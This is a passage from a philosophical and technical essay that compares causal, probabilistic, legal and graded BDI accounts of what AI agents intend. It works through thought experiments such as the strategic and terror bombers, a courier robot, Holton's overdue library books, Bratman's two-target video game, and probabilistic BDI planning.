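The verdict also depends on which outcomes the model treats as separate. In the loop version of the trolley problem, the bystander intends the trolley to hit the man but not to kill him if the model has one variable for the hit and another for the death. If the model has a variable only for the death, and the death stops the trolley, the bystander intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think that the second model suits someone who cannot imagine the trolley hitting the man without killing him.

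A clear advantage of the first model is that its causal test distinguishes the hit from the death, because guaranteeing the death would not stop the trolley. A definition based only on probabilities could not distinguish them, since they always occur together. This fits the view in *Hyperintensional Intention* that people can intend one thing, know that it is equivalent to another, and still not intend the other.

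It also creates an opportunity for excuses. Delaney's *Two Cheers for "Closeness"* discusses a common worry about the doctrine of double effect, which treats intended harm differently from harm that someone merely foresees. The worry is that an apparently intended harm may turn out to be a foreseen harm closely connected to an intended neutral effect. In a causal model, someone who wanted to excuse the bystander would only have to add a variable.

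The definition can miss a goal when the model leaves out a variable. Suppose studying for an exam lowers a student's utility by 1, the good grades it gets her add 10, and the job those grades get her adds another 10, so studying is worth 19. If the job were guaranteed, not studying would be worth only 10, so she would still study. If the grades were guaranteed, the job would follow and not studying would be worth 20, so she would not study. The grades alone therefore explain her choice, and the definition wrongly excludes the job from what she intends.

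Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner repair this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment she gets from good grades and assigning the first 10 to it. Explaining her choice then requires both the accomplishment and the job, so she intends both. She still intends the grades, since they produce everything else. The conditions of Ward and colleagues give the same wrong answer in the original model because they also require a smallest set of variables. The repair works, but the modeler has to know beforehand that the job should count.

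### Knowing what the agent wants

These definitions require a utility function, and one choice reveals little about it. A robot that placed no value on delivering parcels but valued each scratch at 8 would also take the corridor. If the scratch were guaranteed on the lift route, the lift would be just as good for this robot, so it would intend the scratch and not the delivery. An investigator who assumes that a courier robot values deliveries has already assumed most of the answer about what it intends. Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural definition, which replaces the utilities with observations of how an agent responds to changes in its surroundings.

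Model-free reinforcement learning agents have a reward that might serve as a utility function, but they learn which actions tend to earn reward without learning to predict what those actions will lead to. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that even these agents can have intentions. It starts from the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, on which people intend a result if they want it, believe that their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The reward might count as the agent's desire, and because training makes actions that lead to the reward more likely, taking those actions might count as acting on a belief. The paper concedes that this may stretch the word "belief" too far.

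A model-free agent has no causal model of its own in which to guarantee an outcome. An investigator could guarantee the outcome in a different model, but this would show what an agent planning with that model would intend. A model-free agent in Alice's place might keep watering the plants out of habit, even if they were certain to grow anyway.

### Acting because of an effect

Kamm (2025), in *Intention and Genocide*, criticises a related test that philosophers use, the Counterfactual Test. Under this test, an agent intends an effect if, were the action not to have that effect, the agent would have at least some reason, not necessarily a decisive one, not to act or to act differently. When Louis wants both people dead, he would have less reason to plant the bomb if Sibella were going to survive, so both deaths count as intended under this test without the need for sets of outcomes.

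Kamm thinks the test sometimes counts an outcome as intended when it is not. In one hypothetical case, soldiers bomb a military facility, and the bombing will also kill civilians. The local community will be too grief-stricken to rebuild the facility quickly, and the bombing would be pointless if the civilians were going to survive. Kamm holds that the soldiers act *because* the deaths will occur but not *in order to* bring them about. Similarly, someone may choose to go on living because they will not be in pain, without living in order to avoid pain.

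The formal definitions also count the deaths as intended. The soldiers would still have a reason to drop the bomb if only one of the two outcomes were guaranteed, because the community would rebuild a destroyed facility, and the deaths alone would leave the facility standing. If both were guaranteed, the soldiers would have no reason to drop it. The deaths therefore belong to a smallest set of outcomes that explains the choice.

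Kamm proposes a further test. Suppose that after the bombing, the soldiers learn that the civilians have survived, and could kill them by some easy, safe and undetectable means. If they would not, they did not intend the deaths. One could add this step to a causal model as another action. But an agent that maximises expected utility and cares only about outcomes would kill the civilians, as long as the benefit of keeping the facility out of use outweighed the harm of the deaths. Soldiers who would refuse must object to killing people for this purpose, even though they accept the deaths as an effect of the bombing. The formal definitions can represent that objection only if someone assigns the extra killing a negative utility of its own.

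## Whether a high probability makes an outcome intended

Kamm's soldiers are a harder version of an older pair of cases. Bratman imagined two bombers on the same side of a war, each about to drop bombs that will kill the children in a school. The terror bomber wants to kill the children to frighten the enemy into surrendering. The strategic bomber wants to destroy the munitions plant next door, and knows that the explosion will destroy the school too. If both men are rightly certain that the children will die, the probability of the deaths is 1 in both cases. Yet Bratman holds, and most people would probably agree, that only the terror bomber intends to kill them.

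Bratman explains the difference by what each man's plan requires. The terror bomber has to find out when the school is full. If he is also thinking of moving some troops, and learns that the enemy would respond by evacuating the children, he has to give up one of the two plans. The strategic bomber doesn't need to know the school's timetable, and he can still move the troops.

Singh argues in *Intentions* that an agent intending an end should also intend whatever it believes to be a necessary means, but that intending the side effects as well would only distract it. If a means and a side effect are both certain to accompany the end, they are equally probable, so their probabilities can't be used to distinguish them.

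A high probability is even more misleading when the agent is trying to prevent the outcome. Ward and colleagues describe a robot surgeon operating on a brain tumour. The patient will certainly die without the operation and has a low chance, say 0.1, of surviving with it. The robot operates and the patient dies. The robot's intention value was 0.9 for death and 0.1 for survival, so an observer with a commitment threshold of 0.5 would conclude that it intended to kill the patient and did not intend to save them.

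The intention quotient does better because it compares operating with not operating. Operating gives the lowest available probability of death, so the quotient is 0 for death and 1 for survival. But the robot can change the patient's chances by only 0.1, well short of the scope of 0.5 that Cano Córdoba and colleagues require, so they would judge the evidence insufficient.

### Side effects in the logics of intention

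The designers of belief-desire-intention logics knew about this difficulty, which Rao and Georgeff named the side-effect problem. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, an agent's goals include anything it believes is certain to accompany them. If the strategic bomber believes that destroying the plant always destroys the school, destroying the school is also one of his goals.

Cohen and Levesque use persistence to stop this goal from becoming an intention. The bomber has the goal only because of what he believes about the blast. If an engineer convinced him that a wall would protect the school, he could drop the goal without believing that the school was already destroyed or that it never would be. A persistent goal can't be dropped this way, so the school's destruction was not a persistent goal, and he did not intend it.

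This defence works only if the belief can change. Cohen and Levesque accept that if an agent will always believe in the connection, and does not think the side effect has already happened, the side effect also becomes a persistent goal. Suppose a courier robot is committed to driving along the corridor. If its programmer stored "driving here scratches the floor" as a fact the robot could never revise, the robot would have a persistent goal of scratching the floor, but it would not have that goal if it could revise the belief. That seems wrong, because whether the robot can revise this belief has no bearing on what it is trying to do.

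In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent intends only what holds in all the worlds that define its intentions. These may include worlds that the agent doesn't believe possible, such as one in which the robot drives along the corridor and leaves no mark. The robot therefore need not intend the scratch, even if it is certain that the scratch will happen. This solution does not depend on whether beliefs can change.

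Logical consequences are harder to exclude, because they hold in every possible world where the original proposition holds. A person may intend to have an operation without intending to spend a day in hospital, even if the operation entails the stay. Singh grants this in *Intentions*, but thinks that a theory for designing and analysing artificial agents can let them intend such consequences anyway. Someone studying a system from outside looks at the results of its possible actions, and cannot use them to separate a proposition from a consequence that holds whenever it does. Observers who measure the probabilities of outcomes have much the same difficulty separating an intended outcome from a side effect that always happens.

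### Oblique intent

Lawyers sometimes deliberately count side effects as intended. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) discusses an example from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales. A man puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance. He does not want to kill the passengers, but he knows they will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes.

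Ashton shows that the causal tests do not count these deaths as intended. Suppose the owner values the payout at 100, the passengers' deaths at −50, and going shopping instead at 1. Planting the bomb is then worth 50. If the payout were guaranteed, shopping would be worth 101 and he would go shopping. If only the deaths were guaranteed, shopping would be worth −49 and he would still plant the bomb. He therefore intends the payout but not the deaths.

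Ashton accepts this as an account of *direct intent*, which concerns what a person aims at. The courts also recognise *oblique intent*, because otherwise defendants could escape a murder conviction by saying that the death was a side effect. Under the standard direction in England and Wales, from *R v Woollin*, jurors may conclude that a defendant intended death or serious injury only if they are sure that it was virtually certain to result from his actions and that he realised this. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have adopted at least in part, similarly distinguishes between acting "purposely", when a result is the person's conscious object, and "knowingly", when the person is aware that it is practically certain.

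The strategic bomber would have oblique intent towards the children's deaths, even if the law of war gave him a defence. The courier robot would have it towards the scratch if we applied the same standard to robots. Oblique intent brings the law closer to the probability measures, but virtual certainty is a much higher standard than a threshold of 0.5, and the defendant has to know that the result is virtually certain. Results that a person acts to avoid are an exception. Ashton mentions a father who throws his child out of a burning house to save its life, knowing that the fall will cause serious injury. The exception would cover the robot surgeon too.

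The probability of the side effect may also be the wrong one to look at. Suppose the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding. The passengers will very probably survive, but the owner can't get his money unless the plane explodes and they die. A Law Commission draft therefore asks whether the side effect would happen in the ordinary course of events if the person succeeded in his purpose. Ashton's definition uses both probabilities. An agent that does *a* in order to bring about O obliquely intends a side effect S if, for some chosen level C,

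P(S | *a*) > C or P(S | *a*, O) > C.

For the unreliable bomb, the first probability is 0.015 and the second is 1, so the owner obliquely intends the deaths. An observer who knew only the first would have no reason to suspect it. (The definition also implies that he obliquely intends not to go shopping, which Ashton finds slightly strange but unimportant.)

One can accept all this and still doubt that oblique intent is a kind of intention. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility and has never simply described someone's inner state. On that view, a court that finds oblique intent has decided how seriously to treat the bomber, but not necessarily that he was aiming at the deaths. Ordinary speakers make a similar distinction when they say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally but had no intention of harming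 it.

### Long shots

People can also intend improbable outcomes. Davidson describes a writer who presses hard to make ten legible carbon copies but doubts that he will succeed. Suppose his chance is 0.3, and would be 0 if he wrote normally. Davidson thinks that if the writer succeeds, he has made the copies intentionally, but the writer's intention value is below a threshold of 0.5. Cohen and Levesque's definition requires the writer to believe, just before he starts, that he is about to succeed. Because he doubts this, he can't fulfil his intention under their definition, even if all ten copies are perfect. Singh, in *Intentions*, requires only that an agent not believe that it will fail.

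The law supports Davidson's view. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) discusses an assassin who shoots from so far away that he knows he will probably miss. If he hits his victim, he intended to. If a low chance of success ruled out intent, people could attempt murder with impunity by choosing methods that rarely work.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, however, point out that it sounds strange to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win five million dollars, and more natural to say that he hopes to. They also think that a doctor who operates with a 30% chance of complete remission "hopes" to cure the patient. But their definition implies that both people intend the good result, and they concede that it fits ordinary usage best when an action's outcome is nearly certain.

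A minimum probability for intention wouldn't explain why "he intends to win" sounds odder than "he intends to hit him" when the assassin and someone who buys a raffle ticket each have one chance in a thousand. Perhaps the difference is that the assassin's aim guides his shot, whereas the buyer can't influence the draw. "Intends to win" may also suggest a future-directed intention, which the buyer could base other plans on, and he can't sensibly plan on winning. He did buy the ticket in order to win, so winning can still be the aim with which he acted. Ashton seems to allow for this, treating the deliberate purchase of a ticket as what separates an intention to win from a daydream.

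A simpler case is the courier robot, which sets off for the corridor with a 0.9 chance of delivering its parcel, finds a pallet in the way, and turns towards the lift, where its chance is 0.6. An observer with a threshold of 0.7 would say that the robot stopped intending to deliver the parcel when it saw the pallet. But it is still carrying the parcel and heading for the only route left. If it is a belief-desire-intention program, the delivery is still on its stack.

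Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would fix this case, but the same mistake would return if the lift worked only four times in ten. The causal tests have no minimum probability. If the parcel were going to arrive just as often without the robot's help, waiting would be worth 6, the same as taking the lift, so by these tests the robot takes the lift in order to deliver the parcel. The intention quotient also gives the right answer here. It is 1, because the lift is the best option left, and its scope is 0.6. If the lift worked only four times in ten, the quotient would still be 1, but the scope would be too small for a verdict. The same is true of the carbon copies and the assassin's shot, unless the investigator adds scenarios in which success is easier.

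### False beliefs and luck

Ward and colleagues use two causal models to represent the case of Chisholm's nephew, who accidentally runs over a pedestrian who is in fact the uncle he has set out to kill. The pedestrian and the uncle are one person in the model of the world as it is, but two people in the nephew's model, where he wants only his uncle dead. He intends to kill his uncle, but he doesn't intend to kill him by running him over, or to run over the pedestrian at all.

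Suppose the nephew sets out with a 0.8 chance of causing his uncle's death one way or another. No other plan would give him a better chance, and he would have no chance if he stayed at home. His intention value for the death is then 0.8 and his quotient is 1, and both figures correctly suggest that he intends his uncle to die. But they include every route to that death, even routes he never considered, so an observer who relied on them would treat the collision as the success of his plan.

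Probability measures can also miss an intention when the agent has false beliefs. In an example from Ashton, the plane owner plants a fake bomb that a law-enforcement agency has sold him. He thinks it might explode, but the actual probability is 0. The intention value for an explosion is therefore 0, and the quotient is undefined because nothing he could do would make the bomb explode. English law would still treat this as an attempt, because it judges a person's intention by the facts as he believed them to be. To get the same result, an investigator would have to calculate the probabilities from the owner's beliefs. A real bomb that happens to fail is easier to handle, because the measures use the chance of an explosion beforehand.

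### Ashton's criteria

Ashton initially listed twelve things that a legally useful definition of intent for algorithms should do, and reduced them to seven in the version published in 2022. Ward and colleagues summarise the seven, which come to this:

1. **Knowledge of causal effect.** An agent can intend a result of its action only if it foresees that result.
2. **Foreseeable, not likely.** A directly intended result need only be foreseeable to the agent. It can be improbable.
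3. **Subjective judgement.** What counts as foreseeable, and what causes what, depends on the agent's own view of the world.
4. **Independence from success.** Whether the agent intended a result does not depend on whether it happened.
5. **Means-end consistency.** An agent that directly intends an end also directly intends the intermediate results it must bring about to reach it.
6. **Side effects.** An agent can indirectly intend a side effect that it does not desire, as the plane bomber does.
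7. **Commitment.** An agent can intend a future result of future actions only if it is committed to taking those actions.

The second and sixth criteria treat probability differently. An aim can be improbable, but a side effect counts as intended only if it is almost certain to follow from the action or from the aim's success. No single probability threshold can satisfy both criteria, because a threshold near 1 excludes improbable aims such as the carbon copies, and one low enough to include them also includes side effects that are only fairly likely.

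Ward and colleagues argue that their definition meets every criterion except the sixth, which it fails because it covers only direct intent. The intention value does not meet the first or third because it does not depend on what the agent believes, and any substantial threshold violates the second. The intention value automatically meets the fifth, because an agent that can't reach an end without a certain means must be at least as likely to achieve the means as the end.

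The intention quotient need not satisfy the fifth. Suppose a robot needs a key to make a delivery. A fast route gets it to the key half the time, soon enough to deliver, while a slow route always gets it to the key but too late. A robot that takes the fast route has a quotient of 1 for the delivery but only 0.5 for the key, even though it wants the key in order to deliver.

Ashton also tried to use probability to define direct intent. Under one clause in the 2021 version, an agent aims at a result if it could have chosen another action that it thought less likely to cause that result. Ashton justified the clause by arguing that courts reason this way. Someone who fires a loaded gun at another person's head will find it hard to deny that they were aiming to cause harm. But the strategic bomber could have stayed at home, so the clause implies that he directly intends to kill the children. It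 also implies that the courier robot directly intends to scratch the floor, because it could have taken the lift.

The 2022 version instead uses a counterfactual test of whether the agent would have acted differently if its action could not produce the result. The robot would leave the corridor if it couldn't deliver the parcel that way, but not if it merely couldn't scratch the floor.

### The cases compared

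The table applies the accounts to these cases using the figures above. The intention value has a threshold of 0.7. The quotient must be at least 0.75, with a scope of at least 0.5, and does not take other scenarios into account. The causal tests use the agent's own beliefs. The legal column shows whether the law would count the outcome as intended if a person had acted the same way, setting aside any defence.

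| Outcome | Ordinarily seen as the aim? | Legal intent | Intention value | Intention quotient | Causal tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terror bomber kills the children | Yes | Direct | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strategic bomber kills the children | No | Oblique | Yes | Yes | No |
| Courier scratches the floor | No | Oblique | Yes | Yes | No |
| Robot surgeon's patient dies | No | None | Yes | Inconclusive | No |
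| Unreliable bomb kills the passengers | No | Oblique | No | Inconclusive | No |
| Writer makes ten carbon copies | Yes | Direct | No | Inconclusive | Yes |
| Ticket buyer wins the lottery | Disputed | Probably direct | No | Inconclusive | Yes |
| Courier delivers by the lift | Yes | Direct | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nephew runs over his uncle | No | None | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fake bomb destroys the plane | Yes | Direct, as an attempt | No | Undefined | Yes |

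The causal tests match ordinary judgements about aims where those judgements are largely settled, but they leave out the oblique cases in the legal column, which Ashton's extension adds. The intention value matches ordinary judgement only for the terror bomber and the unreliable bomb. It may do better in practice, because what people aim at and what is likely to happen tend to go together in everyday life, and philosophers and lawyers invented most of these cases to separate the two.

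### Probability as evidence

Supporters of the probability measures can reply that the measures were never meant to define intention. Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only to find incomplete evidence of intentional behaviour, partly because they don't know what the agent believes. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues want explanations that help people predict an agent. For that purpose, 0.6 is the right figure for the robot on its way to the lift. An observer with a threshold of 0.7 could reject "it intends to deliver the parcel" as too unreliable a prediction without claiming that the robot has given up.

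Courts also use probability as evidence. Gervais and Nay point out that courts ordinarily infer criminal intent from circumstantial evidence, and Ashton notes that the more obviously likely a result was, the harder it is to believe a defendant who denies foreseeing it. But a high probability is evidence of foresight, and the strategic bomber foresaw the deaths as clearly as the terror bomber did. Evidence of an aim has to favour one possible aim over another. Seeing the courier robot take the corridor does not favour either delivery or scratching as its aim, even though the scratch is certain.

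Counterfactual scenarios can provide such evidence, as the mat in the corridor did. Suppose there is a second munitions plant, just as important as the first, with no school nearby. If the strategic bomber would rather not kill the children, he will attack that plant, and his quotient for their deaths will be 0. The terror bomber will still attack the school, so his quotient will be 1. A strategic bomber who didn't care whether the children died might choose either plant, so this scenario would not always identify him.

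The quotient is undefined in some informative scenarios. If another raid were certain to kill the children anyway, the terror bomber would have no reason to fly, but the strategic bomber would still attack the plant. The causal tests rely on this difference. But neither man could affect whether the children died, so the scope would be 0 and the quotient for their deaths would be undefined. To use the quotient to tell an aim from a side effect, the investigator needs a scenario in which the agent can still cause the side effect but can also achieve its aim without it.

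## Whether intentions come in degrees

People don't usually talk about intending something more or less strongly. This makes it unclear whether a probability of 0.6 could measure how strongly the courier robot intends to deliver its parcel, even if it can't settle whether the robot intends to. McGinn, in *Degrees of Intention*, finds it odd to say "I somewhat intend to go to the gym today", and wonders what it would mean to decide only weakly to go swimming. Beliefs and desires clearly vary in strength, but a person seems either to have made a decision or not. However, the people in Quillien and German's experiments could rate how intentional an *action* was on a scale.

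### What the number might measure

Some of the disagreement arises because a number attached to an intention could measure at least four different things.

The degree of an intention could be the agent's chance of success, which the intention value estimates. That chance falls when a delivery robot has to turn from the corridor to the lift, although the robot may want to make the delivery as much as before.

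The degree of an intention could also be an observer's confidence that the agent has the intention at all. Suppose an observer thinks the robot is equally likely to be trying to deliver parcels or to scratch floors. Seeing it take the corridor doesn't change these odds. Then someone lays the mat. If a delivering robot would use the mat 95% of the time and a floor-scratching one 5% of the time, seeing the robot use it raises the observer's confidence in the delivery hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.95, while the robot's chance of delivering the parcel stays at 0.9.

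The number could instead measure how firmly the agent is committed, meaning how much it would take to make the agent give up or reconsider. Singh's budgets are one such measure. Finally, it could measure a goal's share of the agent's plan when the agent is pursuing several alternatives at once.

These quantities can vary independently. A robot might have a 0.1 chance of delivering a parcel, show every sign of trying to, keep going until its battery runs out, and work on two routes at the same time.

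### The overdue library books

The best-known philosophical case for partial intentions is based on how much of a plan each intention makes up. Holton (2008), in *Partial Belief, Partial Intention*, imagines someone who will lose her library borrowing rights unless she returns or renews her overdue books today. Ideally she would drop them off on her way home from a seminar, but she knows she may get lost in thought and cycle straight home. She could instead renew them online at home, where she keeps her password, but she would need her laptop. So she sets off with both the books and the laptop in her bag.

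She can't rationally fully intend both to return the books and to renew them online, because she knows that doing one rules out the other. But she doesn't merely want to do each of them. Both plans have affected what she packed, and it would be irrational for her to keep the backup plan and leave the laptop at work.

Holton calls her two attitudes partial intentions. He defines an intention as partial if it is designed to achieve some end and the agent has at least one alternative intention designed to achieve the same end. He models this on partial belief. Someone who partially believes that it will rain treats both rain and no rain as live possibilities without being inconsistent. Similarly, partial intentions need not all be achievable together. They still serve much of the purpose of ordinary intentions, since they narrow the agent's options and let the agent coordinate with other people.

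This definition doesn't provide a scale. An intention with one alternative and an intention with five are both partial, but nothing in the definition makes the second more partial than the first. Holton has also expressed doubt that people have numerical degrees of belief as theorists usually understand them, so he probably doesn't want numerical degrees of intention.

### The player with two targets

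An older example raises the same problem for someone who is already acting. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman 1984) describes a video game in which the player guides a missile to a target. The game is hard, and the player doubts she will succeed. She is ambidextrous, so she plays two such games at once, one with each hand. Hitting either target earns a reward, but she knows the machines are linked and will shut down if both targets are about to be hit.

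Her strategy of playing both games is sensible. Suppose that each shot is good with probability 0.3, independently of the other, and that two good shots always arrive together and shut down the machines. She then wins the reward with probability 0.3 if she plays one game and 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 if she plays both.

Now suppose she hits target 1. Bratman thinks she hits it intentionally, since she wanted to hit it, was trying to, and succeeded through skill. If hitting it intentionally required intending to hit it, she would also have to intend to hit target 2, because her attitude to the two targets is the same. She would then have two intentions that she knows she can't fulfil together, which would be irrational. But she isn't irrational, so Bratman concludes that she intends to hit neither. Perhaps she intends only to try to hit each one. On Holton's account, she would instead have a partial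 intention to hit each target.

One could reply that she intentionally hits only "one of the two targets", not target 1 in particular. Bratman accepts this description of someone with a single gun who can only shoot in the general direction of a pair of targets. But this player watches each target separately and adjusts the corresponding hand, and she stops trying to hit target 1 because she sees that she has hit it.

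The formal measures instead give her an intention value of 0.21 for target 1, because she hits it in 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 of her attempts. She could have raised this to 0.3 by ignoring target 2, so her intention quotient for target 1 is 0.21 / 0.3 = 0.7, and it is the same for target 2. Her quotient for hitting either target is 1, because no other strategy wins more often. A quotient below 1 can therefore reflect a divided effort, which is close to what Holton has in mind. But a player who aimed clumsily at target 1 alone might also score 0.7.

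Under the causal tests, both hits are aims. If the hits on target 1 that she gets by playing both games were guaranteed, she could play only the other game and win 0.21 + 0.3 = 0.51 of the time, more than the 0.42 she gets by playing both. The same holds with the targets swapped. Bratman wouldn't call both aims intentions, because he thinks even an intention about what one is doing now has to fit with one's other plans.

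### Complicated intentions instead of partial ones

Several philosophers think that ordinary intentions can account for these cases if we describe the intentions' contents correctly. In a review of Holton's 2009 book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Ginet suggests that the library user intends to return the books if she remembers and to renew them online if she doesn't. These conditional intentions are consistent, and the second explains why she packs the laptop.

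That solution won't work when the agent tries both options at once, since neither attempt depends on the other failing. Ginet's example is someone at double doors who knows that they open only one way but not which, and who pushes one side while pulling the other. Ginet says that this person intends to push and pull, and to open the doors by one of these actions. Likewise, the player could intend to shoot at both targets and thereby hit one of them. Bratman could accept this account of what she intends and still hold that she hits target 1 intentionally.

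Archer, in *Do We Need Partial Intentions?*, agrees that partial intentions are unnecessary but rejects both of these alternatives. If the library user only intends to return or renew the books, she doesn't need to pack them, since she could fulfil that intention with the laptop alone. Archer thinks the conditional version has a similar fault. "If I do not return them, I will renew them" is logically equivalent to "I will return them or renew them", and on Archer's view her intention to return them is enough to satisfy that, so she has no reason to bring the laptop. This inference seems unjustified, because intending to return the books doesn't ensure that she will return them, which is why she wants a backup.

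Archer proposes that the borrower has a full intention to keep her borrowing rights, and intends to *try* to do so in each of the two ways. She can try both even though she can't succeed at both. This explains what she packs only if trying involves doing whatever she can that she believes necessary for success. Archer supports this with the example of Emma, who has $500 and is bidding for a vase. She stops bidding when the price rises above $350, and it is natural to say that she has then stopped trying to buy it.

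Holton had already objected to this kind of proposal, arguing that it would be strange to say the woman intends to *try* to take the books back when the library isn't under siege. He added that if she arrives home with the books still in her bag, she won't even have tried. Archer replies that her forgetfulness is as much an obstacle as a siege, and that people can intend to try something and then forget to. The second reply is clearly right, since people forget to do many things they intended to do.

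Archer also complains that Holton's definition only describes the situation that needs explaining. Under the definition, a partial intention has a rival aimed at the same end, but this doesn't explain what kind of attitude would make it reasonable to have such rivals.

Ferrero's *Pro-Tempore Disjunctive Intentions* (2016) offers a more detailed alternative. A traveller has settled on going either to a conference in Italy or to a festival in Austria, held at the same time. She isn't indifferent between them, as she might be between two cookies on a tray. She expects to find out later which is better, and until then she makes arrangements for both, even if this costs more. Ferrero treats this as one full intention with two stages, in which she is to pursue both trips until she can rank them or has to choose, and then pursue only one. If she later drops Austria, she is carrying out this intention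 rather than giving it up.

Ferrero argues that a plan that includes several options explains more than partial intentions can. In another of Holton's examples, someone wants to remove a fallen tree and is considering a crowbar, a chainsaw, a rope, and a call to a tree company. A partial intention to have the company remove the tree would explain why he phones them, but not why he phones now, if the reason is that he will be busy later preparing the other options. Explaining the timing requires a plan that includes all four options.

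This also seems the better design for a machine. Suppose the courier robot calls the lift while it drives over to see whether the corridor is clear. Its program could store one intention to deliver the parcel, two routes it is keeping open, and a rule for choosing between them. Storing the lift as 0.4 of an intention would give the program less information about what to do next. Holton's cases show that a planner needs a way to keep rival options open, but a list of options with a rule for choosing does this without degrees of intention.

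### Intentions that have to succeed together

Measuring intention by the chance of success provides a scale, and a threshold turns a value on that scale into a yes or no. But thresholds work badly when an agent has several intentions. Suppose the courier robot has two parcels for different floors and delivers each with probability 0.8, independently of the other. An observer with a commitment threshold of 0.75 will say that the robot intends to deliver each parcel. But the probability that it delivers both is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the observer must deny that it intends to deliver both.

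Bratman raised this problem in 1984 against the idea that intending to do something includes believing that one is more likely than not to do it. Intentions are useful partly because they combine into larger plans, so if someone rationally intends A and rationally intends B, it should not be irrational for her to intend both. Beliefs that something is more likely than not don't combine in this way. Bratman's own consistency norm is much easier to meet, since an agent could still carry out a plan with a 0.64 chance of success.

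More reliable agents face the same problem, but with more errands. If each errand independently succeeds with probability 0.95, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.77 for five errands and 0.74 for six, which is just below the threshold.

A threshold can even lead an observer to attribute intentions that the agent could never fulfil together. Suppose the robot has four parcels but room for only three, and leaves one behind at random. If it always delivers what it carries, each parcel has a 0.75 chance of arriving. That meets the threshold, so the observer will attribute a separate intention to deliver each parcel, although the robot can't deliver all four. The preface paradox is a similar puzzle about belief, in which an author reasonably believes each statement in her book but does not believe that they are all true. She can keep those beliefs, but a robot that planned to deliver all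 four parcels would have to change its plan.

One solution is to apply the threshold to the agent's intentions as a whole. *Revising Beliefs and Intentions in Stochastic Environments* (Motamed, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) does this for agents whose actions have uncertain results. It calls an agent's beliefs and intentions θ-coherent if, in at least one Markov decision process that fits the beliefs, some policy achieves all the intentions with a probability greater than θ. Each intention is either present or absent, and the probability applies to the whole set.

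In their example, Theo has $5 and intends to go to an obscure concert that costs $5. If he goes to the ticket office, he has at least a 90% chance of getting in. If he stays at home, there is at most a 1% chance that the venue will post him a free ticket. He then considers also buying a $5 drink at the concert. He could do both if the free ticket came, so the two intentions are coherent when θ is 0. They are incoherent when θ is 0.05, and he has to give one up.

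The same threshold affects what Theo expects to happen. If he intends to go to the concert, he ought to expect to have spent his money by then. With θ at 0, the remote chance of a free ticket would prevent him from concluding this, but with θ at 0.05 he can ignore the policy of waiting at home. News can also force him to change a plan that is still possible. If a friend tells Theo that the band has become famous, his chance at the ticket office might fall to 1%, and he may have to drop the concert. In the older theories of intention revision, he could have kept the intention as long as any chance remained.

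Applying the threshold to the whole set prevents the observer's mistake about the two parcels, but it makes long plans hard to keep. Twenty independent errands, each with a 0.95 chance of success, have only a 0.36 chance of all succeeding, so an agent with θ at 0.5 would have to drop some of them. Motamed and colleagues let θ depend on the application. For an agent with many small tasks, a designer would probably have to set θ quite low, which would also allow some single goals that are rather unlikely to succeed.

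Joint probabilities also show how intentions compete. In *Quantitative Modelling and Analysis of BDI Agents*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues added probabilities to CAN, a programming language for belief-desire-intention agents. Actions can have uncertain results, and the program can use random choices with set weights to select a plan and the next intention to advance. A model checker then calculates the probability that the agent completes its intentions.

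The test case is a robot that has to wrap two products before they get too warm. The first spoils after 10 steps of the program and the second after 14. Standard wrapping is cheap but fails 10% of the time, while premium wrapping always works. The table shows the chance that the robot packs both products when it takes on both jobs first and always uses its preferred wrapping.

| How the robot chooses which product to work on | Chance that it packs both |
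|---|---|
| Always the most urgent | 0 |
| First come, first served | 0 |
| Each in turn | 0 |
| At random, favouring the more urgent | 0.06 |
| The same, but a packed or spoiled product no longer counts as urgent | 0.51 |
| The same, also allowing for the steps still needed | 0.97 |

Choosing which intention to advance mattered far more than choosing the wrapping. With the simplest random method, the robot packed the first product with probability 0.51 and the second with probability 0.28. If these outcomes were independent, it would have packed both with probability 0.14. It actually packed both with probability 0.06, because each product gets warmer while the robot works on the other. Measuring each intention separately would not reveal this dependence.

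The weights describe how the robot divides its attention, not degrees of intention. At the start, the simplest random method chooses the first product with probability 0.73 and the second with probability 0.27. The robot has adopted the goal of packing the second product just as fully as the first, and gives it less attention only because there is more time left to pack it.

### Scores for possible intentions

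Casali, Godo and Sierra attach a degree to the intention itself. In their graded BDI agents, the degree of a belief represents how strongly the agent believes something, and the degree of a desire represents how much the agent wants or rejects an outcome. The degree of an intention represents the trade-off between the benefit and the cost of reaching a goal. Their paper *g-BDI* (2009) describes an agent with separate modules for beliefs, desires, intentions, planning and communication, and "bridge rules" that use the contents of some modules to add to others. One rule makes the agent act on the intention with the highest degree.

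*Normative Deliberation in Graded BDI Agents*, by Criado, Argente and Botti, gives an example about irrigation. The agent desires high quality to degree 1. It believes to degree 0.75 that full irrigation will achieve this, and to degree 0.5 that half irrigation will. It therefore desires full irrigation to degree 0.75 and half irrigation to degree 0.5. It has a plan for each, so a bridge rule gives it an intention of degree 0.75 to irrigate fully and one of degree 0.5 to irrigate by half.

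This example leaves out penalties. A simple way to include them for the courier robot is to count a delivery as 1 and subtract 0.1 for a scratch. The corridor then gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the lift gets 0.6, which are the earlier expected utilities divided by 10.

That suggests that the degrees rank the options from which the agent is about to choose, and a program needs such a ranking. But the robot has an intention of degree 0.6 to take the lift even though it is about to take the corridor, and the irrigator has an intention of degree 0.5 to do something that it won't do. Bratman would say that the agent hasn't settled on anything at this point, and that it forms an intention only when it picks the highest-scoring option. The score also doesn't indicate how firmly the agent will hold to its choice. A designer could build two robots that both gave the corridor 0.8, one of which reconsidered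 at every junction while the other never did.

### Five measurements instead of one

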